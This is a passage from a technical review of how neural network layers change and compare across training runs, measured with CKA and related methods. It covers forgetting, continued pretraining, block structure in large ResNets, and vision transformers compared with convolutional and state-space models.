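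Ramasesh and colleagues then tested whether the changed layers caused the forgetting. They took the network after the second task and returned some layers to the weights they had after the first. Restoring the highest layers brought back much of the lost accuracy, but restoring the same number of the lowest layers did not. The restored higher layers worked even though the lower layers had since been trained on other images, which shows that the lower layers still supplied what the first task needed. The drop in CKA in the higher layers therefore wasn't merely a result of changes in the lower layers.

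Most of the lost information was still somewhere in the network. A linear classifier trained on all the internal activations nearly restored the original accuracy.

| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| After the second task | 47.5% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Linear classifier on activations after the second task | 80.2% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
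| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7% | 42.0% | 54.3% |

After forgetting, this classifier relied more on earlier layers than before. So the loss was mostly in the higher layers' ability to use the information, which fits the result of restoring them.

Two common remedies for forgetting worked by keeping the upper layers stable. One penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the first task, and the other mixes some of the old images into the new training data. Stronger versions of these remedies kept CKA scores in the upper layers higher. Some of the forgetting also seems to come from the second task's output layer, which starts with random weights. The network forgot less when the researchers trained that layer alone for a few epochs (passes through the data) before training the rest. Fine-tuning BERT for classification also begins with a random output layer, so part of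 the change in its top layers may have the same cause.

Large changes aren't always harmful, however. Ramasesh and colleagues analyzed a simplified network in which only the last layer learns the second task and the features g(x) that feed it stay fixed. One training step changes the output for an old image x by

**Δf(x) = −η Σ ⟨g(x), g(x′)⟩ · ∂L/∂f(x′)**

The sum runs over the new training images x′, η is the step size, and the derivative measures how the error L changes with the output for each new image. The inner products are like those in the Gram matrices behind CKA, but each pairs an old image with a new one. If they are all zero, the weights can change by any amount without affecting the old task. The researchers built such a case by rotating the features of the new images, and the last layer changed considerably with no forgetting. There is also no forgetting if the two tasks are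 identical. Forgetting was worst between these two extremes, when the network represented the new images as similar to the old ones but had to give different answers.

### When the lower layers matter most

Continued pretraining, in which a model trains on billions of words from a new field, is a much larger intervention than fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples. Touchent and de la Clergerie found that the important changes during continued pretraining can lie near the input. They started from a 22-layer French model with the ModernBERT design, trained to predict hidden words, and trained two copies on the same 10 billion tokens of biomedical text. One copy continued to predict hidden words. The other switched to predicting the next word, with attention only to earlier words. Both copies then briefly trained on predicting hidden words. The copy that had switched did better on all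 eight French medical tasks, with an average F1 of 61.6 against 58.9.

Compared with the starting model, both copies had changed heavily in their middle and upper layers, as the usual claim predicts. But Touchent and de la Clergerie also measured how much of a difference chance alone would produce. They trained a second copy on hidden words, with the same text in the same order but different random choices of which words to hide and which neurons to switch off temporarily. For each layer, they divided the difference between the two training objectives by the difference between the two seeds:

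**r = [1 − CKA(next-word copy, hidden-word copy)] / [1 − CKA(hidden-word copy 2, hidden-word copy)]**

In layers 0 to 7, this ratio was between 5 and 44. In the rest of the network it was close to 1, which means the choice of objective made no more difference there than the choice of seed. The average CKA between the two seeds was only about 0.50, even though both runs started from the same weights and used the same training text.

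The seed comparison changes how to read the older results, because a drop in CKA from the pretrained model combines changes the new task requires with changes that vary between runs. In the last stage of Neyshabur and colleagues' X-ray networks, much of the change varied between runs, and two fine-tuned copies had a CKA of just 0.16. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, however, the later representations of the CLS token were similar across runs. Distinguishing these cases in a plot of change by layer requires a second run.

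The ratio can exaggerate changes in the lowest layers, because seeds differ very little there and dividing by a small number makes a modest effect look large. But the undivided scores still support the finding, since only the next-word copy changed much in layers 0 to 7. Freezing tests on the French model support it too.

| Training on biomedical text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Hidden words throughout | 58.9 |
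| Next-word detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Detour with layers 0–7 frozen | 59.3 |
| Detour with layers 8–14 frozen | 61.2 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen only in the final phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the lower layers during the detour removed most of the benefit, and the remaining advantage over the hidden-word copy was not statistically significant. Freezing the middle layers made little difference. But no test froze layers 15 to 21, so the top layers may be needed as well. The researchers also did not freeze the lower layers of the hidden-word copy, which would have shown whether new medical text requires changes there regardless of the training objective.

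Changes in the lower layers were necessary for the benefit but not sufficient. Touchent and de la Clergerie copied layers 0 to 7 from the better model into the other and trained a linear classifier to diagnose clinical cases. F1 fell slightly, from 32.8 to 31.9; the full benefit would have raised it to 39.9. Copying the middle layers recovered about a third of the gap, even though those layers could stay frozen during the detour in the earlier test. Each part of the network had adapted to the rest during training, so no single group of layers contained the improvement.

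It isn't clear why the detour affects the lower layers so strongly. Touchent and de la Clergerie credit the denser training signal, since the model learns from every word instead of the 30% that are hidden. But the detour also prevents every layer, including the first, from using later words, and the experiments don't separate these two causes.

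## Wide and deep networks and their late layers, 2019 to 2022

Fine-tuning can change a layer a great deal without the change mattering to the task. Similarly, when networks are very large for their training data, their late layers can have very low CKA similarity between seeds, even though every run is about equally accurate. The explanation emerged gradually, starting with two results about depth from 2019.

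### Where extra layers go

Kornblith and colleagues took a plain convolutional network, without residual connections, and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but going further lowered it. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. The researchers also fitted a linear probe to each layer, a linear classifier trained on that layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Probe accuracy rose with depth in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one it stopped rising less than halfway through. A 62-layer ResNet had no such run of redundant layers.

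Earlier comparisons between networks had suggested a different use of depth, in which the added layers fit between the existing ones, as if the deeper network did the same work in smaller steps.

Later studies found both patterns. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained image classifiers of several designs and probed every layer. In a 19-layer plain convolutional network, the probe at layer 7 reached 95% of the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they call the layers after that point the tunnel. In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer whatever the depth, so adding layers only lengthened it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found the other pattern in two Qwen 2.5 language models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from each layer of the smaller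 model to each layer of the larger one, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth.

The difficulty of the task may determine which pattern appears. Sorting small images into ten classes takes few layers, whereas a language model can probably keep improving its predictions through more of them. In line with this, Masarczyk and colleagues found that training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer.

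Tunnel layers still contribute to accuracy, though, which fell sharply when their weights were reset to the values they had before training. They also discard information. For classes the network had never seen, probes usually worked best just before the tunnel and got worse inside it. CKA between the tunnel's layers was still high in a fully connected network, as one would expect if the lost information lay in small components.

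### The block structure

Nguyen and colleagues studied width and depth more systematically in 2020. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ten seeds per design and up to ten times the usual number of channels. The networks had 14 to 164 layers on CIFAR-10 and up to 224 on CIFAR-100. They also trained ResNets on ImageNet, but only to compare predictions, so all their CKA results come from small images.

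Heatmaps of the smaller networks had the usual checkerboard. As the networks became wider or deeper, the bright square of the block structure appeared, mostly in the last two of the three stages (runs of layers that work at the same image resolution). Its size and position varied with the seed, but it appeared in all five runs shown for one deep and one wide design. Wide networks without residual connections also had it.

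Whether a block appears depends on the network's size relative to what it has to learn. Narrower and shallower networks of the same designs also developed a block when trained on only part of the data. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, the block appeared only in deeper networks.

Probe accuracy improved little from layer to layer inside the block. To test whether the network needed these layers, Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual units (the small groups of layers that each residual connection bypasses) one by one from the end of each stage. They kept the connections, so activations could still pass through. Deletions in the middle stage lowered accuracy only slightly in networks with a block, but more in networks without one. The nonlinear functions in the deleted layers had been about as active as those elsewhere in the network,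 so these layers had not simply been copying their input.

The most important result for matching layers is that, in the wide and deep networks, layers inside the block had very little similarity across seeds, while layers outside it still had some. In a 38-layer ResNet of standard width, which had no block, the heatmap comparing two seeds looked much like the one comparing a network with itself. Likewise, layers of a wide network and a deep one of similar accuracy matched at the same relative depth when neither network had a block, but a block resembled nothing in the other network. These findings come from the colors of heatmaps, so they establish the pattern better than the size of the scores.

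Designs with the same accuracy can also differ in which images they get right. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 ResNets with 62 layers to 100 with 14 layers and twice as many channels. Average accuracy was 94.1% in both groups, but accuracy on individual images differed far more between these groups than between two groups of the same design. On ImageNet, the wide design was slightly better at structures and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%) and the deep one at consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

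### One component passed from layer to layer

The block comes from a single principal component. Because CKA weights components by their eigenvalues, a component with a moderately large share of the variation can dominate the score. Suppose a layer's first component accounts for some share of the variation and 100 others divide the rest equally. The table gives CKA between two such layers in two opposite cases.

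| First component's share of the variation | CKA if the layers share only this component | CKA if they share everything except this component |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

When the first principal component of each layer explains 80% of the variance, CKA is practically the squared overlap of those two components. Two layers can therefore agree in 100 of their 101 directions and still score almost zero if their first components are orthogonal.

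Nguyen and colleagues found that real networks with a block are close to this extreme. In the block's layers, the first component accounted for a large fraction of the variation, and a heatmap of the squared overlaps between first components looked like the CKA heatmap. Removing the first component from each layer before computing CKA nearly erased the block. This hardly changed the heatmaps of smaller networks, where no component dominated.

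The bright square therefore means that consecutive layers pass on the same dominant component, and the dark area between two seeds means that this component differs between them. Neither pattern shows what the component represents or why it would differ between two networks that learn the same task from the same images.

### The images behind the component

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, examined how strongly each test image expresses the dominant component. Most images hardly express it, while a few have values orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, but in a second run of the same design they had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, the dominant images had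 pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

The same images dominated throughout a block, which explains why its layers look so alike. Networks without a block had no separate group of extreme images, and the images with the highest values differed between layers.

Leaving the dominant images out of the CKA calculation tests whether they cause the block, without any retraining. When the researchers left out the 10% of test images that expressed the component most strongly, the block vanished in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

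They also made plain images, each filled with the color of a dominant image's top-left pixel. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, plain blue images produced even larger activations than the photographs, while plain white ones did not. The reverse was true in the network whose dominant images had white backgrounds. The background color alone is therefore enough to cause the large activations.

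If each run has its own dominant images, the formula gives a CKA near zero between runs. Suppose the dominant component is large and equal for 2% of the images in one network, and for a different 2% in the other. The squared overlap of the two patterns is (0.02/0.98)², or about 0.0004. Even with two separate groups of 10%, it is only about 0.01.

Blocks form early in training, but the representations behind them can keep changing after the heatmap stabilizes. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first component began to account for most of the variation after about 30 training steps, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300. The dominant images kept changing long after that, and the block's representations were quite unlike their final versions during the first half of training.

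Other versions of CKA are also sensitive to dominant images. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with cosine similarity and with a distance-based measure of similarity between inputs. On large networks, these heatmaps differed from those of linear CKA, which showed especially strong blocks. Without the dominant images, no version showed large blocks.

### Training without a block

Several changes to training weaken the block or prevent it.

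| Change to training | Effect on the block |
|---|---|
| Penalty when the first component exceeds 20% of a layer's variation | Disappears |
| Shake-Shake regularization, which mixes parallel branches of the network at random | Disappears at every size tested |
| Random changes to the colors of training images | Weaker |
| Starting from a pretrained network | Weaker, but still present in the largest network |
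| Batches of 16 images instead of 128 | Weaker, but still visible in the largest networks |

The effect of random colors fits the finding about backgrounds, because a background color is less useful as a signal if it keeps changing. The penalty, the most direct intervention, did not reduce accuracy. On the full CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where a 218-layer network went from 74.1% to 75.1%, and with only 6% of CIFAR-10, where a 56-layer network went from 77.8% to 79.2%. Large networks evidently don't need the dominant component to classify well. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the penalty may have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to the block.

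### Different features or different images?

Networks trained with the penalty, with Shake-Shake regularization or from pretrained weights were also more similar across seeds. The few images that dominate the late layers of ordinary large networks differ between runs. Together, these findings suggest that the dominant images are the main reason those layers diverge. The low CKA scores are therefore poor evidence that the networks learned different features for recognizing the other images.

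The penalty and the other changes don't prove that those features agree either, because they produce new networks, which may really be more alike than the old ones. Two networks that start from the same pretrained weights would probably resemble each other anyway. A cleaner test would recompute CKA between two ordinary runs after leaving out the dominant images of both. The published removal experiments instead compare layers within a single network.

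The dominant images also reflect a real difference between runs, since one network responds strongly to blue and another to white. But the difference is only in how strongly they respond to a simple image property, and suppressing it doesn't hurt accuracy.

This explanation applies only where a component dominates, so it can't account for late layers that differ in smaller networks without a block, such as those trained for different tasks. Wide networks also don't always diverge, because Kornblith and colleagues had found that CKA between seeds approaches 1 as plain 10-layer networks widen. This seems to contradict the results for wide ResNets, but the two studies used different designs, so width alone can't be the cause of the divergence.

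The training setup probably matters as well. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained ResNets on a version of CIFAR with five million images, without repeating any. They scaled the networks so that even very wide ones kept learning features. The CKA between narrower networks and the widest one rose toward 1 as width increased. With so much data, the networks were less oversized for their task than those of Nguyen and colleagues, who trained for 300 passes over 50,000 images. However, Vyas and colleagues averaged some of their similarity matrices over several random starts, which would hide components specific to one run.

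### Blocks in transformers

*CRaSh*, a 2023 paper on fine-tuning, applied linear CKA to sentence representations in large language models and found that blocks of similar layers emerge there too as models grow. It puts the threshold at 1.3 billion parameters for ordinary text and higher for harder tasks. Relative size plays a similar role in ResNets.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared Pythia models token by token. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the first three layers formed one group, the last layer formed its own group, and all the layers between them formed a large block. The middle layers of the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters were substantially similar to this block, whereas the blocks in ResNets were unique to each model. The middle layers of the 2.8-billion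 model were unlike those of any other model with at least 1 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues point out that the 2.8-billion model's attention heads are unusually small.

A dominant input that all the models have in common could explain the shared block. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the first token of a text develops enormous activations in the middle layers of many language models, including Pythia-6.9B. Its norm (the length of its activation vector) can reach 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual size. They proved that one such token forces a dominant direction on the whole representation:

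**σ₁² ≥ M + αR**

Here σ₁² is the uncentered variation along the largest direction, M is the squared norm of the first token, R is the sum of the squared norms of the other tokens, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. If M is far larger than R, one direction accounts for almost all the variation. In Llama 3 8B, preventing the large activation from forming also prevented the dominant direction from forming.

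The dominant images in ResNets differ by seed, but the dominant input in language models is usually the first token, whatever the model and the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that this token's representation becomes nearly the same across different texts. Two models could therefore score high in their middle layers because the first token dominates in both. This is an inference, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not measure CKA. Brown and colleagues used an estimator that leaves out each token's inner product with itself, so the first token's size alone can't raise the score, but its inner products with other tokens still count and can be very large. The first token also doesn't explain why the 2.8-billion model differs from the rest.

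Language models depend more on their large activations than ResNets do on the dominant component. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), setting these activations to zero severely harms a model, but replacing them with their average over many texts has almost no effect. They act as a constant that the model needs and carry very little information about the particular text.

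Some blocks do reflect shared computation. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) found blocks in vision transformers using the cosine similarity between each token's activations at different layers. This measure doesn't depend on the magnitude of the activations, so a few tokens with very large activations can't dominate it. To test whether layers in a block do similar work, the researchers trained a replacement for DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, that repeatedly applies only two distinct layers. The replacement kept 96% of DINOv2's probe accuracy on ImageNet. In the original model, swapping layers within a block preserved accuracy, while swapping layers between blocks destroyed it.

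Researchers still use CKA blocks to decide where to intervene in a model, often with additional checks. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses them to choose which layers of a vision model to repeat, then tests that choice against other layer ranges. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) combines them with four other diagnostics to find where a language model's middle phase begins. The phase begins at about layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and about layer 34 in Llama-3.3-70B.

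## Vision transformers against convolutional networks, 2021 to 2026

Until 2020, nearly all leading image classifiers were convolutional. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced that year, reached similar accuracy with almost the same architecture as a language model. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to test whether the two kinds of network also represent images alike. It is the main source of the claim that vision transformers' internal representations are structured differently.

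A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere in the image and computes each activation from a small neighborhood in the layer below. Two distant parts of the image can therefore influence the same neuron only after many layers. At the start of each new stage of a ResNet, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows.

A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. The number of tokens and their width stay the same from the first block to the last. The attention sublayers let every token use information from every other, so opposite corners of the image can interact in the first block. Many ViTs also have a CLS token, and their classifier uses only that token's final representation.

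### Uniform layers and stages

Raghu and colleagues compared four ViTs (B/32, B/16, L/16 and H/14) with a 50-layer ResNet and a double-width 152-layer ResNet. The letters stand for base, large and huge, and the numbers are patch widths in pixels. Most of the analysis is of networks trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled images.

Within each ViT, the heatmap was fairly uniform, and even the lowest and highest layers were quite similar. The ResNet heatmaps were divided into stages, and the lowest and highest layers were much less similar. Small samples are unlikely to explain this contrast, because the researchers used an estimator that corrects for CKA's upward bias when there are few inputs, and reducing the batches from 1,024 images to 128 made no noticeable difference.

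The layers of the two architectures matched in order but at different depths. The lowest 60 or so layers of ResNet-50 resembled the lowest 25 or so of ViT-B/32. For ResNet-152 and ViT-H/14, the figures were 100 and 30. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and ViT-B/32 has 12, but these counts include activations recorded inside each block, so they depend on how many points the researchers chose to record. The proportions are easier to interpret. Roughly the lower half of the ResNet corresponds to the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half to the next third.

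The final third of the ViT layers was less similar to all ResNet layers. This may not hold for every model size, since the remaining layers of ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 were still most similar to each other.

The top layers of a ViT can resemble its lower layers, which resemble a ResNet, without resembling the ResNet themselves. This is possible because two layers that each have a CKA score of 0.8 with a third can score as little as 0.28 with each other.

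### Local and global attention

Raghu and colleagues then looked for the cause in the attention sublayers, each of which contains several heads that compute separate attention weights in parallel. For each head, they averaged the distance in pixels between a patch and the patches it attended to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, while all heads in the highest layers were global.

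The training data affected whether the lowest layers learned to attend locally. When trained only on the much smaller ImageNet, L/16 and H/14 developed no local heads in these layers and were much less accurate. ViT-B/32 developed them even when trained only on ImageNet, and its accuracy was similar with or without the larger dataset. This fits the idea that local processing is useful in early layers, where convolutional networks have it by design but ViTs have to learn it. However, the evidence is only a correlation across three models.

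To test more directly how attention distance relates to the representations, the researchers took groups of heads from the first ViT block, ranging from the most local to the most global, and computed CKA between each group's output and the lower ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the average attention distance grew. Because the image set and the ResNet stayed the same, the fall must come from what the heads computed. But the local heads and the lower ResNet layers both compute their outputs from small neighborhoods of the image, which could make them similar even without much learning, so the result does not show that they had learned the same features.

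Raghu and colleagues found the same contrast without CKA, using gradients to measure how strongly each input pixel affected the activation at the center of a layer. The region of influence grew gradually with depth in ResNets, whereas in ViTs it was larger from the start and became global about halfway through the network. The central patch kept an unusually strong influence in ViTs, but this influence was much weaker in the output of the attention sublayers before the residual connection added their input back. So the attention heads collect information from the whole image, while the residual connection keeps each token strongly dependent on its own patch.

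### Residual connections and the uniform heatmap

With residual connections, the representation after L blocks is a sum:

**H_L = H₀ + f₁(H₀) + f₂(H₁) + … + f_L(H_{L−1})**

A vision transformer starts with the patch vectors at the input, and each block adds a term to the running sum. Every later layer contains all the earlier terms, so it will resemble the earlier layers unless the new terms outweigh or cancel them.

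To see how large the new terms are, Raghu and colleagues divided the norm of the signal on the residual connection by the norm of what the sublayer added to it. This ratio, r, was much higher in ViTs than in ResNet-50. If the two signals lie along the same direction and are uncorrelated across images, CKA between the representations before and after the addition is r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.5 for a ratio of 1, 0.8 for a ratio of 2 and 0.94 for a ratio of 4. If the two directions are perpendicular, the scores are higher. Real ratios are less informative than this suggests, because norms include any part of the signal that is the same for all images, which CKA removes by centering.

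The best evidence that residual connections are necessary for the uniform heatmap comes from training ViTs without them in one chosen block. The heatmap split at that block, with high similarity among the layers on each side and very little between the two sides. When the block was in the middle of the network, performance dropped by only 4%, which suggests that a ViT can work reasonably well without the uniformity.

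Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) later removed all the residual connections from ViTs in *Cutting the Skip*. They traced the difficulty of training such ViTs to poorly conditioned attention sublayers, in which some directions of the signal nearly vanish, and solved it by choosing better initial weights. With a second-order optimizer, which takes the curvature of the error into account, their ViTs learned as fast as ordinary ones and reached comparable accuracy. After self-supervised training, which uses no labels, they did better than ordinary ViTs at tasks that require a prediction for every part of the image.

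Residual connections may be a disadvantage for learning abstract features. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, made them weaker with depth and found that features became abstract more gradually, without harm to training. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, removed them from the encoder of an image-generating transformer. The new model produced better images and, with nearly 40% fewer encoder blocks, gave better features for recognizing objects. It also had new initial weights and passed the sum of all its encoder layers to the decoder, so removing the connections may not account for all of the improvement.

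A high CKA between two layers of a ViT also doesn't mean that they contain the same features. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* and instead track individual features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are each active for only a few images. During training, the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often shifted, more often toward the input than the output. Deeper layers settled earlier than shallow ones, the reverse of what SVCCA had found in convolutional networks. But Järve and colleagues analyzed only the CLS token, which contains little information in the lowest layers, as it does in mBERT.

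### Stages matter more than attention

ResNets have residual connections too, so these alone can't explain why the two heatmaps differ. Unlike a plain ViT, a ResNet changes the grid size and the number of channels between stages, so it can't pass its activations unchanged from one stage to the next.

*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) separated the effect of stages from that of attention by testing two transformers with stages: PiT, a staged ViT, and Swin, which also limits attention to small windows. When trained on CIFAR-100, both produced heatmaps with bright squares like those of a ResNet, bounded by the layers that shrink the grid. Park and Kim call this a block structure, but it follows the stages of the design, whereas the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues studied came from a dominant component and varied in position with the seed.

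Removing single units from the trained networks produced a similar pattern. The loss of accuracy rose and fell with the unit's position, repeating once per stage. In a ResNet, removing a layer at the start of a stage reduced accuracy more than removing one at the end.

The MLP-Mixer divides an image into patches like a ViT but mixes them without attention. In a preliminary comparison, Raghu and colleagues found that its layers formed a small block followed by a larger one, and that it was closer to a ViT than to a ResNet. Much of the contrast between transformers and convolutional networks therefore seems to come from whether the network has stages. This conclusion doesn't affect the result about local and global heads, which concerns attention itself.

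### The CLS token and very large activations

The CLS token probably contributes to the pattern in the upper layers. In the first half of the ViT, residual connections carried it forward almost unchanged while the patch tokens changed a lot, and in the second half this was reversed. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the last third of the ViT is unlike the ResNet because those layers mainly work on the CLS token. If the comparison covered all tokens, the CLS token would have to vary a great deal between images for this explanation to hold, since it is only one of 197 tokens when L/16 processes an image 224 pixels wide.

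The patch tokens may change so little because only the CLS token reaches the classifier. *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022) says that training therefore largely neglects the patch tokens of the last block. Raghu and colleagues tested a related idea by training ViTs that average all tokens before classifying, as ResNets do.

In the standard ViT, a token from the last block was most similar to the image patch at its own position, at least away from the edges. This link was much weaker in a version that averages its tokens to classify. Results from linear probes were consistent with this. Probes trained on single patch tokens from the standard ViT classified images poorly, even in high layers, while in the averaging version one token from the last layer did about as well as all of them together. How well a ViT preserves location therefore depends partly on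 how it classifies, and ResNets, which also average, would differ from standard ViTs in this respect even if their layers were otherwise alike.

Tokens with very large norms are another possible cause of the uniform heatmap. Earlier studies found that some background patches in ViTs develop such norms and seem to store information about the whole image. These tokens could make many layers look alike, as the dominant images do in large ResNets. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the uniformity they explain, and their effect may be hard to separate from that of residual connections. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) found that transformers with residual connections develop many extreme activations during training, while those without can keep a nearly normal distribution.

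### Training data

Raghu and colleagues also trained ViTs on parts of JFT-300M and compared them, block by block, with a model trained on all of it. With only 3% of the images (the caption of the plot gives 10%), the lower layers were very similar to those of the model trained on the full dataset. The higher layers needed far more data to become similar, especially in L/16. Even 3% is about nine million images, so the result doesn't show what happens with a small dataset.

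The effect of the data on the higher layers may also be smaller than it looks. Each model comes from a separate training run, and the deeper layers of ViTs vary between seeds even when the data is the same. Training a second model on the full dataset with a different seed would show how much similarity to expect when the data doesn't change.

Linear probes show, without relying on similarity scores between two runs, that more training data improves the middle-layer representations of the larger ViTs. The researchers trained linear classifiers on activations from each layer of L/16 and H/14, using ten ImageNet images per class. Classifiers on the middle layers were about 30 percentage points more accurate when the model had been trained on JFT-300M than when it had been trained only on ImageNet. Among models trained on JFT-300M, middle-layer classifiers were also much more accurate for the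 larger ViTs than for the ResNets.

### The training objective

Both architectures were trained to classify images in the main comparison, so the training objective can't explain the difference between them. But many ViTs are now trained without labels, and their upper layers depend strongly on the training method. Contrastive methods such as MoCo, as well as DINO, train the network to match altered versions of the same image. MAE and BEiT instead hide patches and train the network to reconstruct them.

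*An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) compared small ViTs with a reference model trained on labels. In a ViT trained to predict hidden patches, the lower layers were similar to the reference model's, but the higher layers were much less similar. The higher layers of a ViT trained with MoCo were closer to the reference model's and worked better on tasks with little training data.

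Training objectives don't always predict which models have similar representations. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that the CLS tokens of MoCo and DINO were very similar in the last block. MAE's CLS token was as similar to theirs as it was to BEiT's, although MAE is trained by reconstruction and has no objective for its CLS token. MAE's patch tokens were also more similar to those of MoCo and DINO than BEiT's were.

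Fine-tuning for classification can remove much of the difference. According to *Objectives Matter* (2023), a fine-tuned MAE becomes very similar to a DINO model that was only pretrained. However, the result depends on which activations one compares. Between MAE and MoCo, fine-tuning considerably raised the similarity of the attention sublayers but lowered that of the later feed-forward sublayers. A single heatmap that includes both kinds of activation could hide these opposite changes.

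For ResNets, *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) avoids this problem by analyzing activations inside a block separately from those after the residual connection. It also reports both the score of the corresponding layer and the highest score of any layer, so readers can judge how high the scores are separately from whether corresponding layers match best.

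### A comparison based on neighbors

Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, repeated the comparison of architectures without CKA. They used information imbalance, which measures whether images that are close together in one representation are also close in another:

**Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbor in A**

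N is the number of images, here 10,000. The value is near 0 if the nearest neighbor stays the same and near 1 if the neighbors are unrelated. Since the index uses ranks, a few extreme images can't dominate the average as they can with CKA. Directions with more variation still have more influence on which images are neighbors.

The study covered four large models. A ViT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt were trained to classify ImageNet images. The other two were the transformers DINOv2, which is self-supervised, and iGPT, which predicts the next pixel. In the ViT and DINOv2, representations changed smoothly from layer to layer. In DINOv2 the imbalance grew steadily with the distance between layers, which is better evidence that transformer layers change gradually than that they are uniform. ConvNeXt changed irregularly. The imbalance with its middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3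 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at layer 7.

Mahaut and Baroni also trained probes to recognize single ImageNet classes at each layer. In ConvNeXt, accuracy for one class reached 100% early on, fell to 50% for several layers and then rose again at intervals. They conclude that its layers specialize in different classes. The probes were tested on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set, which has only about five images per class, and this probably exaggerates the jumps. But the same probes gave smoother accuracy curves for the ViT and iGPT.

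Architecture is only part of the reason. A ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was much smoother than the large ConvNeXts trained on labels, though still less smooth than the transformers. Mahaut and Baroni could not tell whether the training objective or the larger amount of data caused this.

Across models, layers at the same relative depth were generally the most similar. Raghu and colleagues found the same order of layers, but in their comparison half of a ResNet corresponded to a quarter of a ViT. The two results are not directly comparable, because Mahaut and Baroni studied ConvNeXt, a newer design than ResNet, and mainly followed one early, one middle and one late layer per model.

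iGPT didn't fit the rule. All its layers were very similar to one another, with an imbalance of at most 0.15, and they were closest to the early layers of the other models. Its middle layers grouped images by content better than its last ones did, which makes sense for a network that has to predict a pixel at the end. A transformer can therefore end with representations very unlike those of other transformers if its objective is different enough.

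Unlike CKA, the index can give a different score in each direction. The late layers of DINOv2 predicted neighbors in the ViT better than the ViT predicted theirs, with imbalances of at most 0.4 compared with about 0.6 in the other direction. DINOv2 seems to keep information that the classifiers discard. Mahaut and Baroni found that simple properties such as color and texture still shaped the neighborhoods in DINOv2's late layers, but much less so in those of the ViT and ConvNeXt.

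### VMamba and MambaOut

State-space models are a newer alternative to attention. They process a sequence step by step and update an internal state, so the computation required grows in proportion to the sequence's length. VMamba applies this to images by scanning them in four directions. MambaOut replaces the scan with a type of convolutional block and classifies ImageNet images about as well. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) used CKA to compare the Tiny versions of the two models.

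The early stages of VMamba and MambaOut were similar. VMamba's final stage differed from all of MambaOut and from VMamba's own earlier blocks, while MambaOut's layers were similar throughout. This is difficult to explain with a simple rule about architecture, because both networks have four stages but only MambaOut, the convolutional one, has a uniform heatmap. Yu and Park recorded only block outputs, which may explain part of the contrast with ResNets.

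They then separated the norm of each token from its direction. In MambaOut, the tokens with the largest norms lay on the object and were the most useful for classifying the image, while in VMamba they were mostly in the background. When the researchers scaled every token to the same norm and classified the image from one token at a time, VMamba did much better. The segmentation scores in the table measure the overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes.

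| Test | VMamba | MambaOut |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, images 224 pixels wide | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy, 768 pixels wide, after fine-tuning | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| Average accuracy from one token, norms removed | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Segmentation, only the new output layers trained | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Segmentation, whole network fine-tuned | 47.9 | 47.1 |
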